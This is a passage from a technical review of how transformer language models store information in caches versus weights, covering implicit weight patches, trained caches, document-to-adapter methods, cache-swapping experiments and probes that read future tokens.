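because multiplying it by $a$ cancels the denominator. Like a ROME edit, this is one column vector times one row vector. Of all the matrices that satisfy the equation, it has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it has no effect on any input perpendicular to $a$.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad a_C = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

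Then $\delta = (2,0)$, $W\delta = (2,2)$ and $a^\top a = 2$, so every entry of $\Delta W$ is 1. The patched matrix gives

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\5\end{pmatrix} = Wa_C$$

The same patch does not work for a second token, whose attention output is $(1,-1)$ without the context and $(1,1)$ with it. The original matrix with the context gives $(1,3)$, but the patched matrix without the context gives $(1,-1)$. The patch has no effect here because $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to $a$, so the second token needs its own patch.

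A single matrix could produce the required output for both tokens, since their vectors point in independent directions. But two-entry vectors have only two independent directions, so meeting these two requirements fixes the matrix's output for every other token, and that output will generally be wrong. In Qwen3-8B the limit is 4,096 independent directions.

In a real layer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so a second change has to add $\delta$ to the layer's output. Dherin and colleagues add it to a bias term, which many current models lack. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) put it in the MLP's last matrix for Llama-style models and in a scaling vector for Google's Gemma models. They extend the result to a whole network by correcting the layers in order, which works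 because each layer then passes the right input to the next.

Their algorithm first runs the model with the full text and records every layer's output, then computes the patches in a second run without the text, so it saves no computation. They tested it on Gemma 3 1B, computing new patches for every token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the original every time. In 16-bit arithmetic, the basic formula matched 87.5% of the tokens and a more stable version matched all of them. When a token differed, they continued the patched run with the original's token, so the percentage measures agreement at each step and not how far the two texts would diverge if each run continued from its own tokens.

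The existence of a patch is not evidence that the model learns from its prompt as it learned in training. No weight changes while the model processes a prompt, and Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because the hardware never computes it. The derivation also requires only that $a_C$ be a vector, so the formula would still produce a patch if we replaced $a_C$ with random noise. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not imply that a transformer carries out such a learning algorithm.

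Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the series of patches, one for each added context token, as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network. They concede that any series of additive changes can be written this way. Their stronger evidence comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where the implicit patches pointed in much the same direction as the updates from actual fine-tuning on the same examples. It is less clear whether this holds for large language models. In work they review, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels on a prompt's examples barely hurt accuracy, which suggests that the examples mostly lead the model to use skills it already has. Wei and colleagues, also in the review, found that larger models do learn from switched labels.

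### One fixed patch for a whole prompt

To be of practical use, a patch has to work for many tokens. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, compute a fixed one from a handful of examples. They run each example with and without an instruction and record the two attention outputs at every layer. The average difference gives a vector to add. For the matrix, they minimise

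$$\sum_i \lVert M a_i - W\delta_i \rVert^2$$

over all the recorded tokens $i$, which gives the best compromise among their separate patches.

On Gemma 3 1B, this worked well for some simple instructions. A patch computed from ten examples made the model multiply three digits correctly every time without the instruction, matching its score with the instruction. The patch's score is somewhat inflated because it is the best of ten training steps, measured on 20 test items. Translation of single French words scored 92.7% with the patch and 97.4% with the instruction. But accuracy at naming a country's capital was only 47.6% with the patch, compared with 79.0% with the instruction, even though the model's weights already held the capitals and the patch had to supply only the request. The paper calls its results on these tasks "highly comparable" to full prompting, which is not true of the capitals.

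New facts were even harder to store in patches. Mazzawi and colleagues tried this with invented dictionaries of up to 32 entries. With 32 entries, the patched model retrieved 91% of the values, compared with 100% when the dictionary was in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 42.7% when they asked in wordings they hadn't used to compute the patch, though it stayed at 100% for dictionaries of one or two entries. The larger patches had evidently fitted the wording of the questions as well as the facts.

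### Loading a cache without processing the text

Pustovit's Knowledge Packs involve no training. The program runs prefill once on a set of facts, saves the cache, and loads it before each question. Later text doesn't change earlier cache entries, so the answers should be the same as when the facts are in the prompt, and they were on his 700 questions. In another test, the model accumulated paragraphs over several searches. After five searches, Qwen3-8B answered 64.0% of the questions correctly whether the paragraphs were loaded from the cache or supplied as text, but it had to process 35 new tokens per query with the cache and 739 with the text.

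Cached facts count toward the limit on context length because they occupy positions. They also take up memory, and attention reads them at every step. Pustovit nonetheless describes this as "zero token cost" and claims that cached facts escape the limit. His system for 5,000 facts takes only 4.2 MB because it stores each fact as text with a search vector, then recomputes the cache of the best match when a question arrives. If each fact were 20 tokens long, saving all the caches for Qwen3-8B would take about 15 GB.

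Two of his results also fit poorly with exact equivalence. After two searches, Llama-3.1-8B scored 59% with the cache and 58% with the text, a difference he attributes to noise. In a test on 200 questions, answers averaged 35 words with cached facts and 11 with the facts as text, although accuracy was almost the same (72.5% and 73.0%). Rounding is unlikely to triple the length of an answer, so the prompts or the generation settings probably differed.

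A cache can be trained directly instead of computed from a text. In prefix tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang introduced in 2021, the experimenter places a few made-up positions before the prompt and trains their key and value vectors to make the correct outputs for a task more probable, while the weights stay frozen. The method was meant for tasks such as summarising, so there was no document in the prompt to compare the trained vectors with.

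Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, use a simplified version to store documents. They set the number of positions, $p$, and start from the cache of the document's first $p$ tokens. On LongHealth, a test on patient records, this starting point gave 55.3% accuracy, compared with 51.3% when starting from the cache of random tokens and 29.9% when starting from random numbers.

Their first attempt trained the cache to predict the document's own text. It learned to recite the document almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but answered other kinds of question badly. They therefore had the model generate questions and answers about short chunks of the document, and trained on those. For each token $x_i$ of such a conversation, with the chunk $c$ it came from, the training minimises

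$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i})\;\|\;p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's next-token distribution with the chunk in its prompt, $p_Z$ is the distribution with only the trained cache $Z$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second departs from the first. Training changes only the numbers in $Z$. Training with this objective gave a score of 33.5 points on a translation test, compared with 24.9 for ordinary next-token training on the same conversations.

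Averaged over the benchmarks, these caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory. The saving ranged from about 10 times on LongHealth to 100 times on questions about scientific papers. In Qwen3-8B, a trained cache of 2,048 positions would take 0.3 GB, while the ordinary cache of a 100,000-token document takes 14.7 GB. The method also worked on a 484,000-token textbook that was too long for Llama-8B's context window, and scored as well as giving the model a hand-picked 60,000-token selection.

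Matching the average score is a weaker result than Pustovit's identical outputs, because a model can match the average while answering some questions better with a trained cache than with the text and others worse. A trained cache, like a deliberately edited one, also influences the output in addition to the prompt and the weights, so someone who inspects only the prompt would wrongly conclude that the answer came from the weights. Running the same prompt without the trained cache would reveal the mistake.

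The separate roles of the trained keys and values are still unclear. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a preliminary study, describes the keys as routers that different caches can share. If that is right, most document-specific information is in the values.

### Training the document into the weights

Context distillation uses the same objective, but it trains the weights. The teacher is the model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's. *Latent Merger* (2026) traces the method to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022).

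Most recent versions leave the original weights frozen and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product the program adds to a weight matrix. A rank-8 adapter on the down-projections of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would take up 9.4 MB, the same as the cache for 64 tokens.

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained adapters and caches of about the same size with the same method, which makes their comparison of the two stores unusually clean. On the translation test, where each was about 0.6 GB, the cache scored 4.5 points higher than the adapter. That advantage may not hold for adapters of a few megabytes, which are closer to what people use in practice.

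Training an adapter for every document is slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead train a second network, a hypernetwork, that produces the adapter in one pass. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes the steps. The frozen language model first processes the document, and the hypernetwork receives the hidden states for all the document's tokens. The hypernetwork condenses them into a fixed-size block of numbers for each layer, and a linear map turns each block into the two adapter matrices. With the adapter loaded, the language model answers questions without the document. Keys and values are also computed from hidden states, so the hypernetwork in effect converts the information used to build a cache into a change of weights.

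Training the hypernetwork takes many documents, but it can then generate an adapter for a new document without further training. In a test that hides one fact in a long text, Charakorn and colleagues report almost perfect accuracy on texts more than four times as long as the language model's context window. On ordinary question answering with limited computing power, the generated adapters did better than standard context distillation. The hidden-fact test is weak evidence that an adapter is equivalent to the full text, because an adapter can pass it by keeping one conspicuous fact and losing the rest.

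*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a variant that generates the adapters for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer separately. *Latent Merger* merges the hypernetwork's internal codes for several documents, then turns the result into a single adapter.

Test-time training changes weights while the model is processing the text. In one common design, a layer replaces its growing cache with a matrix $M$ of fixed size. At each token it uses $M$ to predict the value from the key and takes one gradient step to reduce the error:

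$$M \leftarrow M - \eta\,(M k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.8 27B follow a rule of this kind and also let old content fade. Here the line between the two stores is partly a matter of naming. The layer uses $M$ as a weight matrix, but the text determines its contents and each conversation starts afresh, so in this report's terms it belongs with the cache.

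Eyuboglu and colleagues judged in 2025 that such designs, including TTT and Titans, had to be trained from scratch, were unproven in large models, and recalled details less well than attention. Qwen3.8 27B, a larger model, has since used a related layer, though alongside ordinary attention.

### Choosing a store

The table compares the options for someone who has a document and a stream of questions about it.

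| | Text, or its saved cache | Trained cache | Adapter in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | One prefill | About 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for Llama-8B | Training per document, or one pass through a trained hypernetwork |
| Persistence across sessions | Text works with any model, a saved cache only with the model that made it | Only with the model used in training | Only with the base weights used in training |
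| Cost per query | Attention reads an entry for every token of the text | Attention reads roughly 10 to 100 times fewer entries | No extra cache entries |
| Effect on other requests | None | None | None if the server loads it per request, otherwise all |
| Removing the document | Delete it | Delete it | Unload it or restore the old weights |
| Removing one fact | Edit the text and recompute the cache from there | Train again | Train or generate again |

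The computation saved on each query usually justifies the preparation. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Llama-8B's peak throughput on one H100, in tokens generated per second, fell by a factor of 77 as the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Half an hour of preparation on eight GPUs isn't worthwhile for three questions about a contract, but it is for a company manual that thousands of employees consult. Servers already manage a separate cache for each user, so they need few changes to use a trained cache, while serving many adapters at once takes special software.

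Stored information can interfere with a user's unrelated questions even when it doesn't affect other users' requests. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge. As the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, the model's score fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With trained caches of 0.15 to 0.96 GB, the score started at the same level and fell only to 54.3%. A plausible reason is that cache entries that don't match the question can receive a tiny share of attention, while an adapter acts on every token.

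Deleting one fact from a saved cache takes more than removing its entries, because later entries were computed using the fact and may still carry traces of it. A trained cache or an adapter has no separate entry for each fact. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory methods, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate storage outside the model, such as plain text, as the easiest to audit and delete from, and internal storage as the hardest. They put caches and weight edits in the same category, so their rating favours keeping the source text but doesn't help to choose between a cache and a weight edit.

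Generalisation is the hardest property to judge from published scores, and it depends more on the training than on whether the information is stored in the cache or the weights. The cache that could only recite its document and the patch that failed on new wordings both passed the test most similar to their training. A fair test uses newly worded questions, some of which require combining distant parts of the document, and compares the results with two baselines: the full text in the prompt and no document at all. Without the second baseline, evaluators cannot tell which answers the original weights could already produce.

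## Finding which cached positions carry the answer

Experimenters find the cache entries that determine a model's answer by swapping entries between two runs and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, a form of activation patching. Suppose a prompt says that an order has shipped. If the model only has to look up that fact, the decisive entries are partly those for the word "shipped". But when it has to combine the fact with something else, such as a rule about cancelling orders, several recent experiments have found the decisive entries at later tokens, many of them punctuation marks or formatting.

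### Swapping entries between two caches

The experimenter writes two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "pending" versus "shipped". Both words must have the same number of tokens, so that every later token has the same position in both prompts. Prefill on the two prompts produces a recipient cache and a donor cache. The experimenter picks a set of entries (certain positions, certain layers, keys or values or both) and overwrites them in the recipient with the donor's. The network then processes the last prompt token with this hybrid cache, and the experimenter records the log-odds margin between the two possible answers. The effect of the swap is measured by the recovery, the same ratio $r$ as for any activation patch. A recovery of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the margin moved all the way to the donor's.

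Swapping entries in a finished cache leaves the later entries unchanged, so it measures only what the last token reads directly from the swapped entries. A word can determine the answer completely and still have a recovery of 0, because its effect has already passed into other entries. Patching the residual stream during prefill is different because the changed value also affects everything the network computes from it.

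A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 36,000 combinations of position and layer in Qwen3-8B, far too many to test every subset. Most experimenters start with large blocks and divide the ones that have an effect. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, instead gave a base model and its fine-tuned copy the same prompt and swapped cache entries between them, extending the swapped region one token at a time from the start of the text. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B to always answer in German or in lowercase, the base model's output moved toward the trained behavior mainly when the swap reached a few chat-format markers and the tokens that spell the model's name in the system prompt. Swapping the entries for the user's question added little. The markers and name tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why training could tie the behavior to them.

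Researchers who swap cache entries must decide separately whether to swap those of the last prompt token, because the network has to process that token again to produce an answer. Loos and Eberle tested swaps with and without the donor's entries for this token. The results differed substantially for habits such as giving harmful advice, so researchers have to report exactly where the swapped region ends.

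Running each swap in both directions also helps. Copying donor entries into the recipient tests whether they are enough to change the answer, and copying recipient entries into the donor tests whether the donor's answer depends on the entries that were replaced. The controls below test whether the procedure works and how specific its result is.

| Control swap | Expected recovery | Likely cause of a different result |
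|---|---|---|
| Copy the recipient's own entries back | 0 | A bug, or rounding |
| Copy entries from before the changed word | 0 | The two prompts differ somewhere else |
| Copy every entry from the changed word onward | 1 | The code misses part of the cache |
| Copy an equal number of random later positions | Near 0 | Many positions carry the information |
| Copy the chosen positions from an unrelated prompt | Near 0 | Any disturbance there moves the margin |

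*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also recommends testing on families of prompts not used in the original experiment. This matters most when the experimenter chose the positions because they had large effects.

### Conclusions stored after the facts

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, started from a practical question. When one field changes in a long prompt, can a server refresh that field's cache entries and reuse the rest? In the simplest example, the prompt contains the rule "cancel an order only if its status is pending" and the status of one order. Changing "pending" to "shipped" changes the correct action from cancelling to refusing. Li compared four caches:

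| Cache | Entries for the field | Entries after the field | Recovery on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 by definition |
| Field-only | New | Old | −0.028 |
| Full-downstream | New | New | 1.0 |
| Oracle (fresh prefill) | New | New | 1 by definition |

The score of 1.0 is a check on the procedure. The later entries can reflect the new value only if the network computes them from the new field entries, so this cache should match the oracle. The finding is that the margin did not move toward the new answer at all in the field-only condition.

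Li proposes that during prefill, later tokens attend to both the rule and the field, and the network computes the conclusion at those tokens' positions. Their cached keys and values, which Li calls "notes", then store the conclusion, and the last token retrieves it by attending to them. Alternatively, the later entries may hold only copies of the field, which the last token combines with the rule.

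To rule this out, Li kept the field the same in both prompts and changed one term in the rule, which reversed the correct action. Swapping the entries after the changed term gave a recovery of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models, while swapping the changed term's own entries gave −0.007 to 0.007. Copies of the field cannot explain this result, but the later entries could still hold a copy of the changed rule term, which the last token then compares with the field.

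Two further tests make that less likely. Li crossed two field values with two versions of the rule, so that neither alone predicted the correct action. A linear probe could still read the action from a later punctuation or formatting token, about twelve layers before the scores at the last token settled on an answer. Li also took the average difference between activations for the two actions and inserted it at one such token. This moved Llama-3.1-8B's margin 22–23% of the way to the other action, while a random direction moved it 1%. The shift was smaller on Gemma-2-9B (10%) and Mistral-7B (7%), and near zero on Qwen3-8B, so the causal evidence for a stored conclusion is weaker than the probe result suggests.

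Only a few positions seemed to matter in the first three models. Li ranked the later positions by the effect of swapping each one alone. Swapping the top eight together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the difference, while swapping eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. In a typical prompt, the positions with the largest effects were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the instructions just before the answer. Other researchers have found rhyme information at line breaks, which, like punctuation, separate parts of a text. Because Li chose the top eight for their large effects, the gap between them and random positions would probably be smaller on new prompts.

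The gap was also smaller in a replication. Averaged over Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the best eight positions recovered 0.95, but eight random ones recovered about 0.5 (0.48 for Gemma-2 alone). In these runs the information was evidently spread over many positions. The replication used a different task and different models, so it is unclear which change caused the smaller gap.

According to Li's abstract, the field's own share of the decision is under 1%, but this is true only for some tasks. Field-only recovery was close to zero when the answer required two steps or the prompt used ordinary conversational wording. It was 0.25 to 0.63 when the question asked for little more than the field's value. With Llama-3.1-70B and a field inside a stored user profile, it was 0.55. A plausible explanation is that the last token reads a stated fact directly when it needs only that fact, and relies more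 on later entries when the answer has to be worked out.

### The same swap when the model reasons first

All these results come from models that answer immediately. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the field-only swap scored 1.00 for giving the correct new decision, compared with 0.00 without reasoning. In one recorded case, the customer's account had changed from verified to suspended. With the field-only swap, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning before giving the right action, compared with 249 with a fresh cache.

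Each reasoning token can attend to the refreshed field, and once the reasoning restates the new value, later tokens can attend to that restatement too. The field's entries were therefore sufficient for the answer when the model reasoned first, even though they had almost no effect when it answered immediately from the same prompt cache. A claim about which positions carry an answer has to specify whether the model answers immediately or reasons first.

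Li also compared cache edits with ROME and with training a LoRA adapter, using Llama-3.1-8B and the order-status task. ROME and LoRA both changed the decision for the intended order, but they also wrongly changed it for all eight test orders that were still pending and altered half of the ten unrelated decisions. The cache edit, which refreshed the field and appended one line announcing the new status, changed only the intended decision. It took 114 milliseconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for LoRA and 5.6 for ROME, which also needed a one-time preparation of 11.6 seconds.

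This comparison supports keeping temporary facts about one customer out of shared weights, but it doesn't help locate the original information. Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change an answer by editing layers that did not supply it. The LoRA result also assumes that the server applies the adapter to every request.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* is a single-author preprint from the company Pine AI, and it promotes a caching method based on the finding. Several of its tests used only 12 or 18 cases. Support from other groups is therefore important.

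### Answers from facts the model can no longer read

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, tested whether later cache entries carry a fact by removing the entries for its original statement. They first stated in the prompt that register S is online, and later only that register M mirrors S. They ran prefill on the whole text, dropped the entries for the first statement, and asked about M. They then repeated the run with S offline. The remaining entries covered the same text at the same positions in both runs, so any difference in the answer had to come from information stored in those entries during prefill.

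Among the pairs in which the two runs of Qwen3-8B gave different answers, the answers followed the dropped value in 99 and went against it in none. In a repeat with 256 pairs, the answer depended on the dropped value in 131. So later entries can carry a fact that the model can no longer read directly, but they did not change the answer in roughly half the pairs.

Wording made a large difference. When the later statement said that an alert flag "was made consistent with" a check result, a Qwen3 model recovered the dropped value 94% of the time. With "was written from", it did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. Yet a linear probe could read the value from the later statement's entries at least 99% of the time under all sixteen wordings, so the value was encoded even under wordings that didn't lead the model to use it. The model's recovery of the value also weakened as the number of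 possible values grew, and it never recovered a three-digit number.

Zhou and colleagues studied the opposite problem, how to make an old fact disappear. They hid superseded records by preventing later tokens from attending to those positions. If a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and an update changes the number to 18 and says to keep the earlier unit, hiding the first record removes both the old number and the word "hours", which is still needed.

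Hiding the old record increased the margin of the new value over the old one in all eight models tested, by 7.06 to 22.81 nats compared with hiding an equal number of irrelevant tokens. But six of the models gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit or gave the wrong one, and the Gemma models often failed to stop after the answer. All 198 lost answers still had a positive margin for the new value. The margin rose because the old answer became much less probable. The new answer usually became somewhat less probable too. Hiding only the old number preserved all 60 answers in every model.

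A second experiment shows that hiding a record does not remove its effect on later entries. The prompts gave facts that the model had to combine, then updated some of them. For example, one early record named the creator of the comic-book character Abe Sapien, another named that person's employer, and an update changed the creator. The correct answer was the old creator's employer for questions about the past and the new creator's employer for questions about the present.

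Zhou and colleagues first hid the superseded records. The researchers then either recomputed the later entries with those records hidden, or deleted the hidden entries and moved the later ones up without recomputing them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question | Records hidden | Later entries recomputed | Later entries moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Past | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
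| Qwen3-4B | Present | 86.3 | 93.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Past | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Present | 66.3 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Past | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Present | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 |

Recomputing the entries at their original positions lowered scores on questions about the past by 20 to 41 points, while moving the entries barely changed them. The loss therefore came from changing the entries' contents. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer was still in the visible text, and these cases accounted for nearly all the loss from deleting the records and reprocessing the rest. The models still had access to the employer's name but no longer had the information that identified it as the answer.

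The same leftover information could also interfere with answers about the present, which improved after recomputation, clearly so in the two Qwen models. *KVEraser* (2026) replaces only the erased passage's entries with trained ones, and acknowledges that the later entries it reuses still reflect that passage.

### One edit carried past an unchanged token

In the experiments so far, the two caches differed because the prompts differed. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) made the caches differ by editing a single activation, then tracked the difference past a token that was the same in both runs. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they added about 1.8 to one activation in the MLP of layer 29 (counting from 0) at the last position before the answer, it answered 15.

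Both runs first produced the digit 1, and the experimenters removed the edit before the network processed that digit. Any remaining effect had to come through the cache. Since layer 29 computes its keys and values before its MLP runs, the edit could change the cache only in layers 30 to 35, and only at that one position, which the saved caches confirmed.

After the first digit, the margin of 7 over 5 was +0.390 nats without the edit and −0.030 with it. Swapping all the affected entries reproduced the other run exactly, and the self-swaps had no effect. Huang and Liu then swapped entries two layers at a time and found that layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the shift in either direction. For example, inserting the edited entries from these two layers into the unedited run lowered the margin from +0.390 to +0.104.

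Within those two layers, swapping only the values moved the margin by about 54% of the full shift, and swapping only the keys moved it by about 14%. Most of the effect therefore came from what the position passed on, and less from how strongly later attention matched it. The two effects are not fully separate, because changing a value in layer 32 alters the residual stream from which layer 33 computes its query. Huang and Liu had required in advance that values alone produce 80% of the effect of keys and values together, and the result fell just short in at least one direction.

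This experiment is unusually complete, but it covers only one prompt, which Huang and Liu chose because its answer changed. Of 199 measured conditions across 18 prompts, this was the only condition that changed the most probable number. The numbers 17 and 15 were nearly tied at the start, with a margin of 0.390 nats, while the median margin across the prompts was 19.8 nats. The result shows that an edited cache can carry an influence past an unchanged token, but not how often this changes an answer.

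It also says little about secret-number games, because the experimenters themselves introduced the difference that the cache carried.

### Hybrid caches, redundant copies and changed answers

A hybrid cache can contain combinations of entries that no text would produce. In Li's field-only cache, the entries for the status reflect "shipped" while the later ones reflect "pending". The output shows which entries prevail when they conflict, but not necessarily how much each contributes in an ordinary run, where they agree. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common patching methods often push a network into states outside its normal range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate a route to the answer that the network does not normally use.

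Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for such cases. They gave four language models hidden routes that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could respond to unusual states. They switched the routes off to identify the patches whose success depended on them, then checked whether two common measures of distance from normal states could identify the same patches. The measures scored between 0.21 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even if a patched state looks normal, the patch may not have worked by the normal route.

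Liu and Chen's test limits later MLP activations to the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. It detected the hidden routes well when individual activations left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. In the original models, at most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on out-of-range activity. The share was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, which used a trained patch that could not use the main signal. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, so the rate for cache swaps is unknown. Patches trained to produce a chosen answer seem riskier than entries copied from another run.

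Free generation can reveal damage that a margin misses. When Loos and Eberle swapped in the base model's cache throughout a text-parsing task, the fine-tuned models fell into repetition loops in 17% to 41% of their outputs. Counting these outputs as losses of the trained skill would have overstated how much the skill depended on the cache.

Redundant copies make an important position look unimportant. Suppose ten positions hold the same conclusion and the last token averages them. Swapping any one gives a recovery of 0.1, although each contains the whole conclusion. Li trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, on the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found something similar. One feature distinguished the two conclusions perfectly, but changing it alone had almost no effect on the decision. Changing the top thirty together recovered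 0.54. A failed swap at one position is therefore weak evidence that the position lacks the information, and swapping groups of positions is a better test.

Counting changed answers is also a poor substitute for measuring the margin. In Huang and Liu's experiment, swapping any of the three pairs of layers in the edited run restored the answer 17, but none of the reverse swaps produced 15. The swaps moved the margin by similar amounts in both directions, but the edited run started 0.030 nats from a tie, while the unedited run started 0.390 nats away.

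The same problem appeared when they divided the attention heads that read the cache in layer 33. Replacing the output of head 26 moved the margin by 0.153 nats, and replacing the other 31 heads together moved it by 0.034, but either replacement restored the answer 17. On a differently worded prompt, a 5% larger version of the original edit lowered the 7-versus-5 margin from 10.93 to 10.57. This shift was nearly as large as the one that had turned 17 into 15, but the answer did not change.

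## Reading future outputs from present states

The activations at one position in a text may already contain information about tokens several positions later. Researchers test for this by training a probe or similar decoder to predict a later token from those activations. The test is easy to run, but it is much harder to rule out that the decoder itself computed the later token from information about the prompt preserved in the activations.

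### Setting up the test

The experimenter first chooses a position in the text, a layer and a distance ahead. At distance 1 the target is the ordinary next token, so only distances of 2 or more test look-ahead. The last layer's output never enters the cache, so a positive result there does not show that later steps can use the information. To find out what later steps can use, the experimenter should train the reader on cached keys and values.

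The network then processes several thousand texts and continues each one. The experimenter stores the chosen activations and labels each with the token that the network produced $k$ places later. Greedy decoding works best, because under sampling the later random draws limit any reader's score. The experimenter has to split the texts into training, validation and test sets by document, so that near-copies of a passage don't end up in two sets. In Qwen3-8B, 36 layers and four distances make 144 readers, and the best of 144 will look good partly by luck. The experimenter should therefore use the validation set to choose which layer to report, and the test set to compute the score.

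The baseline needs the most care. With fixed weights, the activations $h_t$ are a function of the text, so they can't contain more information about a later token than the text does:

$$I(h_t;\, x_{t+k}) \le I(x_1,\dots,x_t;\, x_{t+k})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A reader of unlimited size could run a copy of the model on the text and predict every greedy token perfectly. A test can therefore show only that the later token is easier to read from the activations than from the text. The useful measure is the gain,

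$$\text{gain}(\ell, k) = \text{accuracy from } h_t^{\ell} - \text{accuracy from the text alone}$$

where both readers have about the same size and the same training data. A stronger text-only reader, such as a small language model trained on the same targets, makes the test stricter.

### A perfect score without planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

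Suppose this model has one token per number, and the experimenter stores its residual stream at each even number from 0 to 98. The target is the number three places later, so at "6" it is "12". The model only has to add two to the last number, so it doesn't need to represent 12 when it is at "6". A probe can still score 100% by learning a table of 50 pairs, because the stream is different at each number. Guessing among the 50 targets scores 2%, so the probe appears to gain 98 points.

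Several controls expose the mistake:

| Control | Score for the counting model | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sized reader, given only the text | 100% | The gain is zero |
| Same probe on the embeddings, before the first layer | 100% | No layer had to compute anything |
| Same probe on an untrained copy of the network | 100% | Training did not create the information |
| Same probe, with an arbitrary label for each number | 100% | The probe can memorise a table |
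| Train on 0 to 48, test on 50 to 98 | 0% | The probe learned pairs and no general rule |

The control with arbitrary labels is a version of the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019.

A text-only baseline can also be too weak. Suppose half the texts count in twos and half in fives. Three places after "10", the number is 16 when counting in twos and 25 when counting in fives, so a baseline that receives only the last number is right half the time. The probe can still score 100%, because attention has brought information about the previous number into the state at "10". This 50-point gain again involves no planning, and it disappears when the baseline receives the last two numbers. For ordinary prose, the baseline should receive the whole text.

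### Future Lens and later readers

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic measurement of this kind in *Future Lens*, using GPT-J. They decoded tokens up to four positions ahead from a single hidden state, and knew of no earlier work that had decoded that far. They trained their decoding methods on 100,000 positions from a large text collection and tested them on another 1,000.

Two of the four methods for reading the hidden state were linear maps, one to the vocabulary and one to the network's final hidden state at the later position. The other two used activation patching. For example, the researchers took the state at the last token of "Madison Square Garden is located in", inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt, and checked whether GPT-J continued with "New York City". The unrelated prompt was an ordinary phrase in one method and ten vectors trained to bring out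 what the state contained in the other.

At distance 2, the trained prompt reached just over 48% accuracy at best, and the linear readers about 25%. A bigram baseline, which predicts a token from one earlier token, scored 20.1%. The trained prompt did best with states from the middle layers, while the immediate next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

The 48% is less impressive than it looks. When the network predicted "York", it had already received the true token "New" as well as the transplanted state. A state inserted at layer 14 also passes through GPT-J's remaining 14 layers, which could retrieve the city even if the state contained only the building's name. The linear readers had neither advantage, and they beat the bigram baseline by only about five points. That baseline did not use the rest of the context, which averaged 535 tokens. Pal and colleagues also tested only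 positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

Accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the text was. At distance 2, it was 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where its confidence was above 90%. Names of people and places were no easier to predict than other text. The experiment shows that one state contains information about more than one upcoming token, but much of the measured accuracy may come from passages whose continuation was obvious.

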